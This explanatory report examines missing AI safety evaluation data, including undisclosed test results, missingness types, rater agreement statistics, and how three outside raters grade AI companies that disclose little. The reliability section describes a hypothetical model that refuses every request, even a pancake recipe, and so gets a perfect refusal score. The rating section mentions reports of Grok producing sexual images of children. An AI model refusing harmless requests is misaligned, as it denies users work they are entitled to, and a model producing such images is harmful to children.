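# Estimating missing AI safety evaluation data with third-party raters and proxies

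## What safety data are missing, and what is used in their place?

AI safety evaluation measures how likely an AI model is to cause harm and how well its developer guards against that. Evaluators test models mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. They judge developers from published policies, test reports and answers to questionnaires. Both kinds of record have large gaps. A missing value is a result or fact that an evaluation needs but that is unavailable because nobody measured it, the developer did not publish it, or the test result was unusable.

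The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, contains four of these gaps. Outside experts graded nine AI companies for the index, which draws on four collections of safety benchmarks: HELM Safety and AIR-Bench from Stanford, TrustLLM, and a dashboard from the Center for AI Safety. Together they cover behaviors such as refusing to help with violence, protecting private data and staying honest under pressure. Eight of the companies have a model with an average score in every collection, but all four entries for Meta's model, Muse Spark, are marked "Not available".

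The panel still had to grade Meta on current harms, and gave it a D- using five other indicators, including watermarking, user privacy and the company's record of safety incidents. This is a rater's grade, a judgement that a third-party rater (one independent of the developer) makes from whatever evidence there is.

A proxy is something measurable that evaluators use in place of a property that is hard or impossible to measure directly. For example, evaluators can't ask volunteers to try building a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, OpenAI instead judged GPT-5.5's biological risk using tests that included 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments.

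Imputation estimates missing values from the available data. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026), a paper on shortening benchmarks, tested 18 language models on 61,498 prompts covering capabilities such as coding and mathematics. It was missing 47,521 of the results (4.29%), partly because some model versions had become unavailable. It then predicted them with a statistical model trained on the other results.

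### Why the values are missing

Some safety data are missing because nobody ran the test. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no outside testing of its model before release. The same table row lists "No public mention" for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, which is weaker evidence of missing tests, since outside testing may still have taken place.

Other results exist but are kept private. OpenAI told the institute that some evaluators prefer not to share their full findings publicly, and gave some of the testing by the US and British governments as an example. This can be reasonable, because a detailed account of what a model knows about pathogens could itself be dangerous. But outsiders cannot tell whether something was removed for security or to avoid embarrassment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on placing evaluators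 inside AI companies, proposes that redactions should protect sensitive information without hiding findings merely because they are unfavourable.

Terms of service may hinder outsiders who want to run the missing test themselves. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) read the terms of nine companies that sell access to their models. Six either restrict benchmarking or forbid competitive use in ways that may discourage outside evaluation. Seven of the nine publish safety metrics, but none gives outsiders a way to verify that the model on sale is the one in the safety report. A developer can change a model's filters or instructions after release without announcing it, so a published score may describe a system no longer in use.

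A test can also malfunction and still produce a score that looks valid. The Future of Life Institute's table lists a score of 0.00 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. Random guessing among the three options would get about a third of the answers right, so the zero probably means that the scoring program, which requires an exact match, could not read the model's answers.

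Some safety data are missing because the tests would be illegal. In most countries, the law forbids making sexual images of children, even to check whether an image generator would refuse. *Position* (2026), a paper on this problem, includes an audit of the public documentation for 14 widely used image and video generators. Among those with a model card (a developer's published description of a model and its tests), only OpenAI's Sora models had sections on child safety and abuse material. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no model card. The auditors add that a generator may have safeguards that aren't documented.

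### How much is missing

The most careful count covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents, or 1,350 fields in all, and found no public information for 227 of them. The University of Cambridge's February 2026 announcement of the project, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gave an earlier figure of 198, which still circulates, but the AI Agent Index website now gives 227.

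The 17% of fields that were empty were concentrated in two areas, safety and how agents interact with websites and other software. Of the 240 safety fields, which cover matters such as guardrails, third-party testing and known incidents, 135 were empty. Safety would therefore account for well over half of the empty fields, but less than a fifth of all fields. Agents for business workflows lacked 66% of their safety information, browser agents 60% and chat agents 44%. Internal safety results were missing for 25 of the 30 agents, and information on third-party testing was missing for 23. Anthropic's Claude Code had information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information in one.

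Staufer and colleagues also distinguished three kinds of blank. "None found" means they found no public information, "None" means they confirmed the feature was absent, and "Not applicable" means the question did not fit the agent. A scorecard that records all three as zero loses these distinctions.

Test results for the underlying models are even scarcer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from the university's institute for human-centered AI, shows which results developers reported for seven well-known models on nine capability benchmarks and nine benchmarks for safety and responsible AI. Developers reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results but only five of the 63 possible safety results, three of them for Claude Opus 4.5. Stanford HAI points out that the companies do run safety tests internally, so they may well have run some of the missing tests without publishing results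 that outsiders could compare.

When a result is public, there is usually no result from another party to compare it with. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, but most model-and-benchmark pairs had no result. Of the pairs that did, 98.2% had results from only one party. Reporting on social impacts is patchier. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) covered 186 reports and seven types of impact. Depending on the type, 50% to 92% of the reports had nothing on it.

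Public information about AI companies seems to be getting scarcer. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, and its average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Some of that drop may come from new criteria, and some from four new entrants, all of which ranked in the bottom half, but new entrants cannot explain why Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 or Mistral's from 55 to 18. Public accounts of third-party audits also vary a good deal, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites analyses that found their quality declining.

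### Three kinds of missingness

The damage from a gap in the data depends more on its cause than on its size. Statisticians distinguish three cases. Here, Y is the value that may be missing, and X is everything the evaluator can see.

Values are *missing completely at random* when the chance of a gap depends on neither X nor Y. An example is a network fault that drops one response in a hundred, regardless of model or question. The remaining responses are a fair sample, and the evaluator loses only some precision. Real faults are rarely this random. In *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, 232 outputs are missing, and 140 of them belong to one model, Muse Spark 1.1. Another, GPT-5.6 Luna, lacks 77 of its 270 workplace-chat outputs, including every output for six of the 27 chat scenarios. With 1.15% of the data missing, this clustering had little effect on the ranking. When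 the researchers rescored all 18 models on only the scenarios that every model had completed, the top and bottom of the ranking stayed the same, and seven models in the middle changed places, each within its published margin.

Despite the name, values are *missing at random* when the chance of a gap depends on X but, for any given X, not on Y. The agent figures may fit this definition. Developers disclose less about the safety of business agents than of chat agents. Suppose that, within each type, agents without safety disclosures are as safe as those with them. An evaluator could then estimate each type separately, weight the estimates by the number of agents of each type, and get an unbiased overall estimate. This result depends on the assumption that disclosure is unrelated to safety within each type, which the published data cannot confirm.

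Values are *missing not at random* when the chance of a gap depends on Y itself, even for a given X. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of whether open models can help explain closed ones, gives an example. The researchers needed the probability that a model assigns to each possible answer. Models that run on a company's servers return only the 19 most likely options for the first word or word fragment, so an answer's probability is missing when it is too low to make the list. On one language benchmark, between 13.5% and 51.0% of these values were missing, depending on the hosted model, while none were missing for the open models. Because the researchers knew that a missing probability had to be lower than those on the list, they could substitute a low value. A developer that publishes its good safety scores and withholds its bad ones creates the same kind of gap, but does not announce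 a cut-off.

Missing safety scores are hardest to estimate when developers withhold the low ones. Suppose five models would score 95, 90, 85, 60 and 50 on a safety test, and their developers publish only scores above 80. The published scores average 90, but the true average is 76. An imputation method that learns from the three published scores will fill in the missing ones with values near 90 instead of 60 and 50. Raters who rely on the same published evidence will be biased in the same direction. They can mark a company down for not publishing, but they have to guess by how much. Researchers can validate a proxy only on models for which they have both the proxy and a measurement of the real property, which here means the high-scoring models. Fifty more scores published under the same policy would make the estimate of 90 more precise but no more accurate.

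It also becomes hard to tell a good method from a bad one when whether a value is missing depends on the value itself. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) compares ten ways to fill gaps in survey data. When answers were missing at random, two common checks on the filled-in answers ranked the methods in much the same order as their actual error did, with rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.83, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. When the gaps depended on the missing answers, the correlations fell to 0.08 and 0.01. This failure doesn't appear to be specific to opinion data.

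It is uncertain whether safety data are missing in this third way. Five safety entries against 36 capability entries looks like selection, and Staufer and colleagues see a similar imbalance among agents as a weak form of "safety-washing". Another explanation is that safety has fewer tests that everyone accepts. Stanford HAI notes, for example, that a fairness measure suited to a hiring tool may be useless in a clinic. Both explanations are probably partly right, but separating their effects would require the missing scores.

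### Reliability, validity and agreement

Reliability is how far repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same answer. Validity is how far a measurement captures the property people use it to judge. A measure can be reliable without being valid. For example, if a test counts how many of 100 dangerous requests a model refuses, a model that refuses everything, even a request for a pancake recipe, will score 100 every time, whoever runs the test. That score doesn't show whether the model can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. (HELM Safety includes a test of helpfulness alongside harmlessness, which should expose such a model.) A measure does need to be fairly reliable to be valid, because a score that varies widely from one run to the next can't track anything closely.

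Checking reliability takes at least two measurements of the same thing, so someone who sees only one figure can't do it. When Reuel and colleagues compared results from more than one organisation for the same metric, the figures differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Differences in prompts and settings may account for much of this.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from -1 (one falls as the other rises) through 0 (no relation) to 1. Researchers use it to test a proxy against the thing it stands for. It is a poor test of whether raters agree, because two raters' grades can correlate perfectly without ever matching, as happens when one always grades companies one letter below the other.

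The share of cases on which two raters agree has a different weakness, which is luck. Say two people each label the same 100 model answers as safe or unsafe:

| | Rater B: safe | Rater B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: safe** | 84 | 6 |
| **Rater A: unsafe** | 6 | 4 |

If two raters label 100 answers as safe or unsafe, they might agree on 88. But if each rater calls 90% of the answers safe, two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance, which here gives (0.88 - 0.82) / (1 - 0.82) = 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Had each rater called half the answers safe, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 88 matches would give a kappa of 0.76. In safety work, unsafe answers are often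 rare, so a rater who never notices one can still agree with a careful colleague most of the time.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, even when some labels are missing, and can count a B versus a C as a smaller disagreement than a B versus an F. For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the companies or models being rated. A value of 0.7 means that about 70% of the variation comes from those differences and the rest comes from the raters and noise.

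Two reviewers working for Reuel and colleagues sorted 730 recommendations about AI evaluation into categories and reached kappas of 0.865 to 0.895, with alphas of 0.916 to 0.964 where an item could take several labels. These values are high, for a task in which both reviewers had written categories and the text in front of them. The annotators of the agent index differed on only 37 of 1,350 fields, but that figure is not corrected for chance. The second annotator was also reviewing an existing entry, which makes agreement easier than starting from a blank one.

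## How do outside raters grade companies that disclose little?

Third-party raters work mostly from what companies publish, so they have to decide how to treat missing disclosures. They can count them as failures, look for other evidence, or give no grade. The Future of Life Institute, the French nonprofit SaferAI and the university team behind the Foundation Model Transparency Index each take a different approach, and all three describe their methods in enough detail to show how missing disclosures affect a company's grade.

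### The AI Safety Index

For its summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. (A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will identify and limit severe risks from its models.) The evidence came from public material up to 3 June 2026 and a 35-question survey about matters companies rarely disclose, such as whistleblower protections and ties to outside testers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the survey, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

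Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. The institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so each reviewer decides what matters most. The institute converts the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, and averages the reviewers' grades within each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domains.

This method has no fixed rule for missing information, and reviewers don't always treat it the same way. Of the four companies (out of nine) with no published safety framework, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F in that domain, while Z.ai and Alibaba got a D-, partly because reviewers credited their dedicated safety teams. On governance, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. All three got an F, even though other reviewers noted that nobody had reported retaliation against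 whistleblowers at these companies.

The grades depend heavily on the reviewers' discretion, so the choice of reviewers matters. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates who share significant concerns about advanced AI. They may judge nondisclosure more harshly than other reviewers would. The institute tries to prevent one kind of misjudgment by giving reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, since a Chinese developer subject to binding rules may have less reason to publish voluntary commitments.

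The panel gave Meta a D- in current harms even though it had no benchmark results for the company, a large gap in the evidence. One reviewer cited Meta's record on children's safety and a $375 million jury finding. DeepSeek also got a D-, but on quite different evidence, since it had benchmark results and they were poor. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any reviewer marked Meta down for the missing results.

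Refusing the survey can lower a company's grade in two ways. Answering it is one of the ten indicators in the information sharing domain, and the answers can also supply information missing from other domains. For example, Meta and Google DeepMind have no published whistleblowing policy, but reviewers could credit them for details they gave in the survey or for related material such as an anonymous hotline.

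The direct penalty is probably small. If reviewers weighted the ten indicators equally, going from an F to an A+ on this one would add 0.43 to a company's score in the domain and 0.07 to its overall score. Even that could change a grade, since xAI's overall score of 0.65 is just below the 0.70 needed for a D-. The indirect penalty is harder to estimate. xAI fell from a D in the previous edition to an F the first time it left the survey unanswered. But the reviewers also criticised xAI over reports that its Grok model had mass-produced sexual images of children, so the missing survey can't be the whole explanation.

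### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI grades only safety frameworks. Its December 2025 edition covers twelve companies that promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish a framework and then did so. It uses 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment, and governance. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes a July 2025 edition that also had 65 criteria. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so a company's current score may differ from its December 2025 score.

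Raters give a framework 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths for biological risks or as economic damage for cyberattacks. A framework with nothing on the subject gets 0%, and one that barely mentions it gets 10%. Vague wording also loses points, so "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

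SaferAI's researchers grade a company only on its framework, whereas the Future of Life Institute's reviewers look elsewhere for evidence to fill gaps. SaferAI's first edition drew on all public documents. The researchers later dropped that approach, partly because companies differ greatly in how much they publish, which could favour the larger ones, and partly because a research paper may describe something a company tried once and then abandoned. In 2022, for instance, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for harmful behaviour without a fixed list. SaferAI wouldn't credit that practice unless it also appeared in Anthropic's framework. All twelve companies score between 0% and 10% on committing to look for unknown kinds of risk, though some may still do so in practice.

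Overall scores run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because SaferAI took its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their risk management. But a framework that combined the best existing text on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could do much better by copying their competitors.

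A company's score falls if its framework doesn't address a criterion, but a company that publishes no framework gets no score. Cohere published a framework and came last in the ranking. Mistral, Z.ai and four other organisations made the same promise in Seoul but had not published a framework, so they don't appear in the ranking.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Unlike the other two, the Transparency Index is meant to measure disclosure itself. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large models on which other products are built, on 100 indicators worth one point each. The indicators cover what goes into a model, the model itself, and its use after release. Two team members separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion.

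A company gets no point for an indicator if it doesn't disclose the information, though a good explanation can sometimes earn one. If a developer trains its model in another company's data centre and doesn't know how much energy that took, it can get the point by saying so and naming the company that does know. It can generally also get the point by making clear that a contract forbids disclosure. Commercial secrecy is not an accepted explanation. Anthropic's entries describe the information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators.

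Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write their own reports: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The team compiled reports for six more that it considered too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. The other ten got no score, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, which all declined. Here, as with SaferAI, silence can keep a company out of the ranking, unless the team considers the company important enough to score anyway.

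For those six companies, information marked as undisclosed might also exist without anyone having found it. The team searched by hand and also had an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 4, search the same kinds of source. On average, the agent found extra information on 13 indicators per company and missed information that people had found on eight. It was best at finding scattered facts about how companies distribute and monitor their models, and worse at questions that required closely reading a few long documents. The researchers still had to check its findings, because some looked relevant but weren't.

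Every company then had a chance to respond to its draft scores. On average, companies clarified or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and their final scores were 9.71 points higher than the drafts. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. A company that ignores the draft may therefore lose points for facts it would have been willing to share.

### Why the average transparency score fell

The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% (14 of 19) in 2024 to 30% (seven of 23) in 2025, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. The longer contact list explains little of the fall, since seven of 19 would still be only 37%.

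The published scores also allow a rough breakdown of the fall in the average score, from 58 to just under 41. Nine companies appear in both years, and Wan and colleagues give enough figures to calculate the change for eight of them. The ninth, AI21 Labs, lost fewer than ten points, so we can estimate the nine companies' 2024 average to within a point.

| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 14 companies scored in 2024 | 58 |
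| The nine scored in both years, in 2024 | about 55 |
| The same nine, in 2025 | 49 |
| All 13 companies scored in 2025 | 41 |

About two thirds of the 17-point fall therefore came from changes in which companies were scored. Five relatively open companies left the index, which lowered the average by about three points. Adding four newcomers, which averaged 21.5, lowered it by more than eight. The remaining five or six points came from lower scores among the companies that were scored both times.

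Participation seems to matter within that smaller fall too. Seven of the nine companies wrote their own reports in both years, and their scores fell by an average of only one or two points. The other two, Anthropic and Mistral, wrote their own reports in 2024 but left the team to write them in 2025. Anthropic, which still discussed its draft scores with the team, lost five points, while Mistral lost 37. Part of Mistral's loss came from a change in the model assessed, from one with publicly downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to one without.

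The average openness score of the seven companies that kept reporting changed little, but most of them scored lower and two scored much higher. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI lost 14.

The seven companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 scored 54 on average, and the other six scored 25. Part of the gap arises because the reports contain facts that outsiders could not have found. But companies that refuse to write a report may also be more secretive in general. To test this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as downloadable weights or terms of use. Companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of six. The others averaged 3.5, so they were less open even where writing a report made no difference, but the gap was smaller than in the full index. Both explanations probably hold, though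 six indicators and 13 companies are too few to show how much each contributes.

The new indicators make the comparison across years even less certain. Only nine of the 100 are unchanged, 36 are revised, and 55 are new. Many are stricter. For example, a company could once get a point for clearly describing several things its model could do, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Other changes made points easier to get, such as asking for the five largest sources of data instead of all of them. To find the net effect, someone would have to score the 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators.

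Some of the decline is real, because some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. These examples don't show how much of the decline came from secrecy rather than from the new indicators.

### Poor disclosure or poor practice?

A company that tests its models carefully but publishes nothing can get the same grade as one that doesn't test at all. This is the main objection to using these grades to judge safety. It applies less to the Transparency Index, which measures disclosure, than to the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings, which people read as judgements of how well companies manage risk.

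Some companies withhold information for reasons that have little to do with safety. One told Wan and colleagues that its team was too busy to write a report. Another said this kind of transparency didn't suit a company that sells to businesses, although the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Google said that details of its computing power and model design could help competitors or people trying to reverse-engineer its models.

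Mistral told Axios that the AI Safety Index penalises open models, because the businesses that use them decide how to deploy them and can add safety controls suited to their needs. A rater who looks only at the developer may miss such controls, but that doesn't explain all of Mistral's low grade. Mistral also did much worse than most of the other companies on the safety benchmarks, which outside researchers designed and which don't depend on what Mistral publishes about its practices.

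Raters argue that companies owe the public information about their safety practices. SaferAI says it chose criteria covering practices that companies should document publicly, so that regulators and others can check the companies' plans before a risk appears. On this view, missing documentation is a fault in itself, even if a company's private procedures are good.

Raters have the strongest case for marking down nondisclosure where the law requires disclosure. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not done so. They also reviewed five summaries from other developers, and four passed, including those from Hugging Face and a Swiss public project, so the task is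 manageable. A rater can mark down the three companies for this without guessing what their training data contain. But no comparable law covers many of the practices that SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute grade.

Both raters acknowledge that even when a company ought to have disclosed a document, its absence is little evidence of what happens inside the company. The Future of Life Institute says that companies' control over what they disclose makes it difficult to tell poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation. It tries to limit the problem by choosing indicators on which companies visibly differ. For example, it doesn't grade how much companies spend to protect their models from theft, because they rarely publish it. It also has to assume that official reports are truthful.

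SaferAI concedes that a company with strong internal practices could score below one with weaker practices and clearer documents, and that outsiders can't tell the two apart without independent audits. A 0% for silence may understate a company's practices but can't overstate them, because it is the lowest possible score. Scores for written commitments can be too high or too low. For example, xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. In its winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute also described a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their safety practices.

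The institute's own grades allow a rough test of whether companies that disclose less are also less safe. Of its six domains, current harms depends least on what companies say about themselves, because it includes benchmark results and reported incidents. The five companies that answered the survey average 1.82 in this domain, roughly a C-, and the four that didn't average 0.60, below a D-. Not answering therefore appears to be a bad sign, but the evidence is weak because there are only nine companies and the same panel gave all the grades, knowing who had answered. Alibaba is also an exception. It published no framework and didn't answer the survey, yet it got a C- for current harms, well above Meta, which had published a framework and answered the survey.

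Raters also say that low grades push companies to disclose more, and there is some evidence for this. When the Transparency Index first asked companies for reports in 2024, the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. An earlier study cited by Wan and colleagues found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies that had promised the US government they would protect their models from theft had published nothing about how they did it. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies disclosed their measures, some because the index asked. The two groups of companies differ, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

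More recent figures are less encouraging. Fortune (2025) reported that five of eight companies answered one Future of Life Institute survey and five of nine answered the next, though the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies and that more than half had taken part after little interest at the start. The number of companies writing reports for the Transparency Index halved in a year. Wan and colleagues suggest that the biggest developers want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have little reason to aim for the top. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle.

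The incentive can also reward better documents without better practice. G42, an AI company, came third in SaferAI's ranking with 24%, and SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework it graded. That help may well have improved how G42 manages risk, but the score would have risen either way, because SaferAI grades the text. Companies thinking of publishing their first framework risk a low score, because SaferAI will start scoring them once they publish, and eight of the twelve companies it has scored got 20% or less.

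## Why do raters disagree about the same company?

In its December 2025 ratings, SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard run by Zach Stein-Perlman, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain the difference in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They graded only the commitments in each company's safety framework for SaferAI, while other raters also count things like safety research and model cards. Meta's framework had more explicit commitments on risk modelling (working out how a model could lead to harm) and more detail on monitoring after release. DeepMind's framework lost points for discretionary wording such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

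The scorecard's figures mostly support this explanation. AI Lab Watch (2025) scores companies in seven weighted categories, and a copy of the site from July 2025 has DeepMind at 21%, about 16 points ahead of Meta. In risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities, DeepMind scores 29% and Meta 1%. Multiplied by the category's 27% weight, that gap accounts for 7.6 points of DeepMind's lead. Safety research accounts for another 3.9. Together, the two categories make up about 70% of the lead, and both largely reward tests and research that SaferAI doesn't count.

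### Scope, measurement and weight

Researchers have studied this kind of disagreement most thoroughly in ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance performance, mainly for investors. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six rating agencies on the 924 firms that all six had rated in 2014. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, while credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99. Krippendorff's alpha for the ESG ratings was 0.55, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

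Berg and colleagues split the disagreement into three parts:

- **Scope** is what a rater counts. One agency may include lobbying while another ignores it.
- **Measurement** is how a rater scores a given thing. Two agencies may both grade labour practices, but one looks at staff turnover and the other at court cases.
- **Weight** is how much each thing counts towards the total.

To separate them, the researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and averaged each agency's indicators within a category. They treated each overall rating as a weighted sum, R = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + ..., where C is a firm's score in a category and w is that category's weight. They estimated each agency's weights by finding the values that best reproduced its published ratings, which worked well for most agencies.

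The difference between two agencies' ratings of a firm has three parts. The scope part comes from categories that only one agency covers. To isolate the measurement part, the researchers gave both agencies the same weights on the categories they share, so any remaining difference had to come from the scores. The weight part is whatever is left over. Across all firms and pairs of agencies, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%.

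The share for weight stayed small when the researchers changed their method, but the order of measurement and scope is less certain. In an alternative calculation, scope mattered as much as measurement. The split also depends on how broadly the categories are drawn. If only identical indicators counted as measuring the same thing, the agencies would share no categories and all the disagreement would be counted as scope.

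Surprisingly, some of the measurement disagreement is about plain facts. Whether the same person is both chair and chief executive should be easy to look up, but the agencies' scores correlated at only 0.59. On lobbying, two agencies' scores were negatively correlated, so firms that did well with one tended to do badly with the other.

Missing data may explain part of the disagreement. When an agency had no data on a firm in a category, Berg and colleagues entered a zero, which assumes that missing information means poor performance. If another agency did have data, the difference would count as measurement disagreement even though the two agencies had not made conflicting judgements. The agencies also have their own rules for missing data. S&P Global told the researchers that some raters don't allow a firm to score well on an indicator if it doesn't answer the corresponding question.

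The researchers also found a halo effect, in which an agency that scores a firm well in one category tends to score it well in others. The effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores, after accounting for the firm and the category. One possible cause is that agencies assign analysts to firms instead of topics, so an analyst's general opinion of a firm affects every score. The AI Safety Index could have the same problem, because its reviewers grade the same company in several domains. Anthropic leads five of the six domains in the July 2026 edition, which could reflect a halo effect or better practices in those domains.

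Raters can disagree a great deal even when their categories have the same name. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (Smith, Grossman and colleagues, 2026) compares three services that tell advertisers whether a news article is safe to advertise beside. When two services rated an article, they disagreed on whether it was safe 23% of the time. When all three rated one, at least one disagreed with the others 42% of the time, though some of that increase comes from simply adding another rater. For hate speech, the services disagreed on 87% of the articles that at least one had flagged. That figure excludes the many articles that no service flagged, so it understates their overall consistency.

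### Applying the split to AI companies

AI Lab Watch scores DeepMind higher than Meta in all seven of its categories, so DeepMind would lead whatever the weights. Most of the gap comes from scope, although scope is hard to separate from measurement here. Both raters consider testing for dangerous capabilities, but SaferAI looks for a commitment to test, while AI Lab Watch looks for the tests themselves. One could call these different topics or different ways of measuring the same topic.

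A cleaner comparison would have two raters grade the same documents on the same criteria. The safety frameworks domain of the AI Safety Index comes close. The Future of Life Institute took the domain's four indicators from SaferAI and used evidence that SaferAI provided, but had its own reviewers do the grading. In July 2026, the reviewers gave DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, whereas SaferAI ranks Meta above DeepMind.

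This comparison is only suggestive, because the frameworks changed between the two ratings. SaferAI graded Anthropic's May 2025 policy. Anthropic replaced it in February 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised the new version for weakening a commitment to pause development. DeepMind had also updated its framework, adding material on manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. But these changes probably don't fully explain the reversal. In the institute's winter edition, published in the same month as SaferAI's ratings, DeepMind was even further ahead of Meta, with a C+ to Meta's D+.

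The two sets of graders agree on several details. SaferAI gave Meta 41% for risk modelling, the highest score of any company, and the institute also credited Meta with "strong threat modeling" in its July 2026 report. SaferAI gave DeepMind only 12% for governance, and the institute's reviewers criticised DeepMind's lack of clear decision-making authority. The two groups may have read the frameworks similarly but put more weight on different parts of them.

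SaferAI's own scores show that a modest change in weights would be enough to reverse the order:

| | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23% | 22% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 21% |
| Risk treatment | 20% | 27% |
| Risk governance | 15% | 12% |

If risk treatment counted for 40% and the other three for 20% each, instead of 25% for all four, DeepMind would lead 21.8% to 21.0%. The institute's reviewers, who choose their own weights, praised DeepMind for tying its safeguards to a published set of security levels, which belongs under risk treatment. Weight may matter more here than in the ESG study because the two companies' scores are so close.

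### How closely do the rankings match?

Five companies have both a SaferAI score and a July 2026 grade from the Future of Life Institute for a published framework. A rank correlation compares the order in which the two raters put them:

| Company | SaferAI score | SaferAI rank | Institute's grade | Institute's rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 1 | B- | 1 | 0 |
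| OpenAI | 33% | 2 | C+ | 2 | 0 |
| Meta | 21% | 3 | C- | 4 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4 | C | 3 | 1 |
| xAI | 16% | 5 | D | 5 | 0 |

The formula is 1 - 6S / (n(n² - 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences and n is the number of companies. Here that gives 1 - (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.90.

With only five companies, this correlation is weak evidence of how closely the two rankings agree. Five of the 120 possible orderings would give a correlation of at least 0.90, so two unrelated rankings would match this well about 4% of the time. That is some evidence that the rankings are related, which few people would doubt. SaferAI scores OpenAI and Anthropic only one point apart, and if the institute had also put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, the correlation would fall to 0.80.

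The correlation also varies a lot between editions of the index. The Future of Life Institute's winter edition gave Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind a C+ and Meta and xAI a D+. If tied companies share the average of their ranks, the correlation with the same SaferAI scores is 0.58. In the July 2025 edition, where DeepMind, Meta and xAI all got a D+, the correlation is 0.87. Some of these changes reflect new frameworks, but with so few companies, small changes in grades can have large effects.

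The correlation between raters also depends on which companies are included. The institute also graded four companies that had no framework and that SaferAI did not score. Treating those four as tied for last in SaferAI's ranking would raise the July 2026 correlation from 0.90 to 0.95, but would add no information about how the two raters judge actual frameworks.

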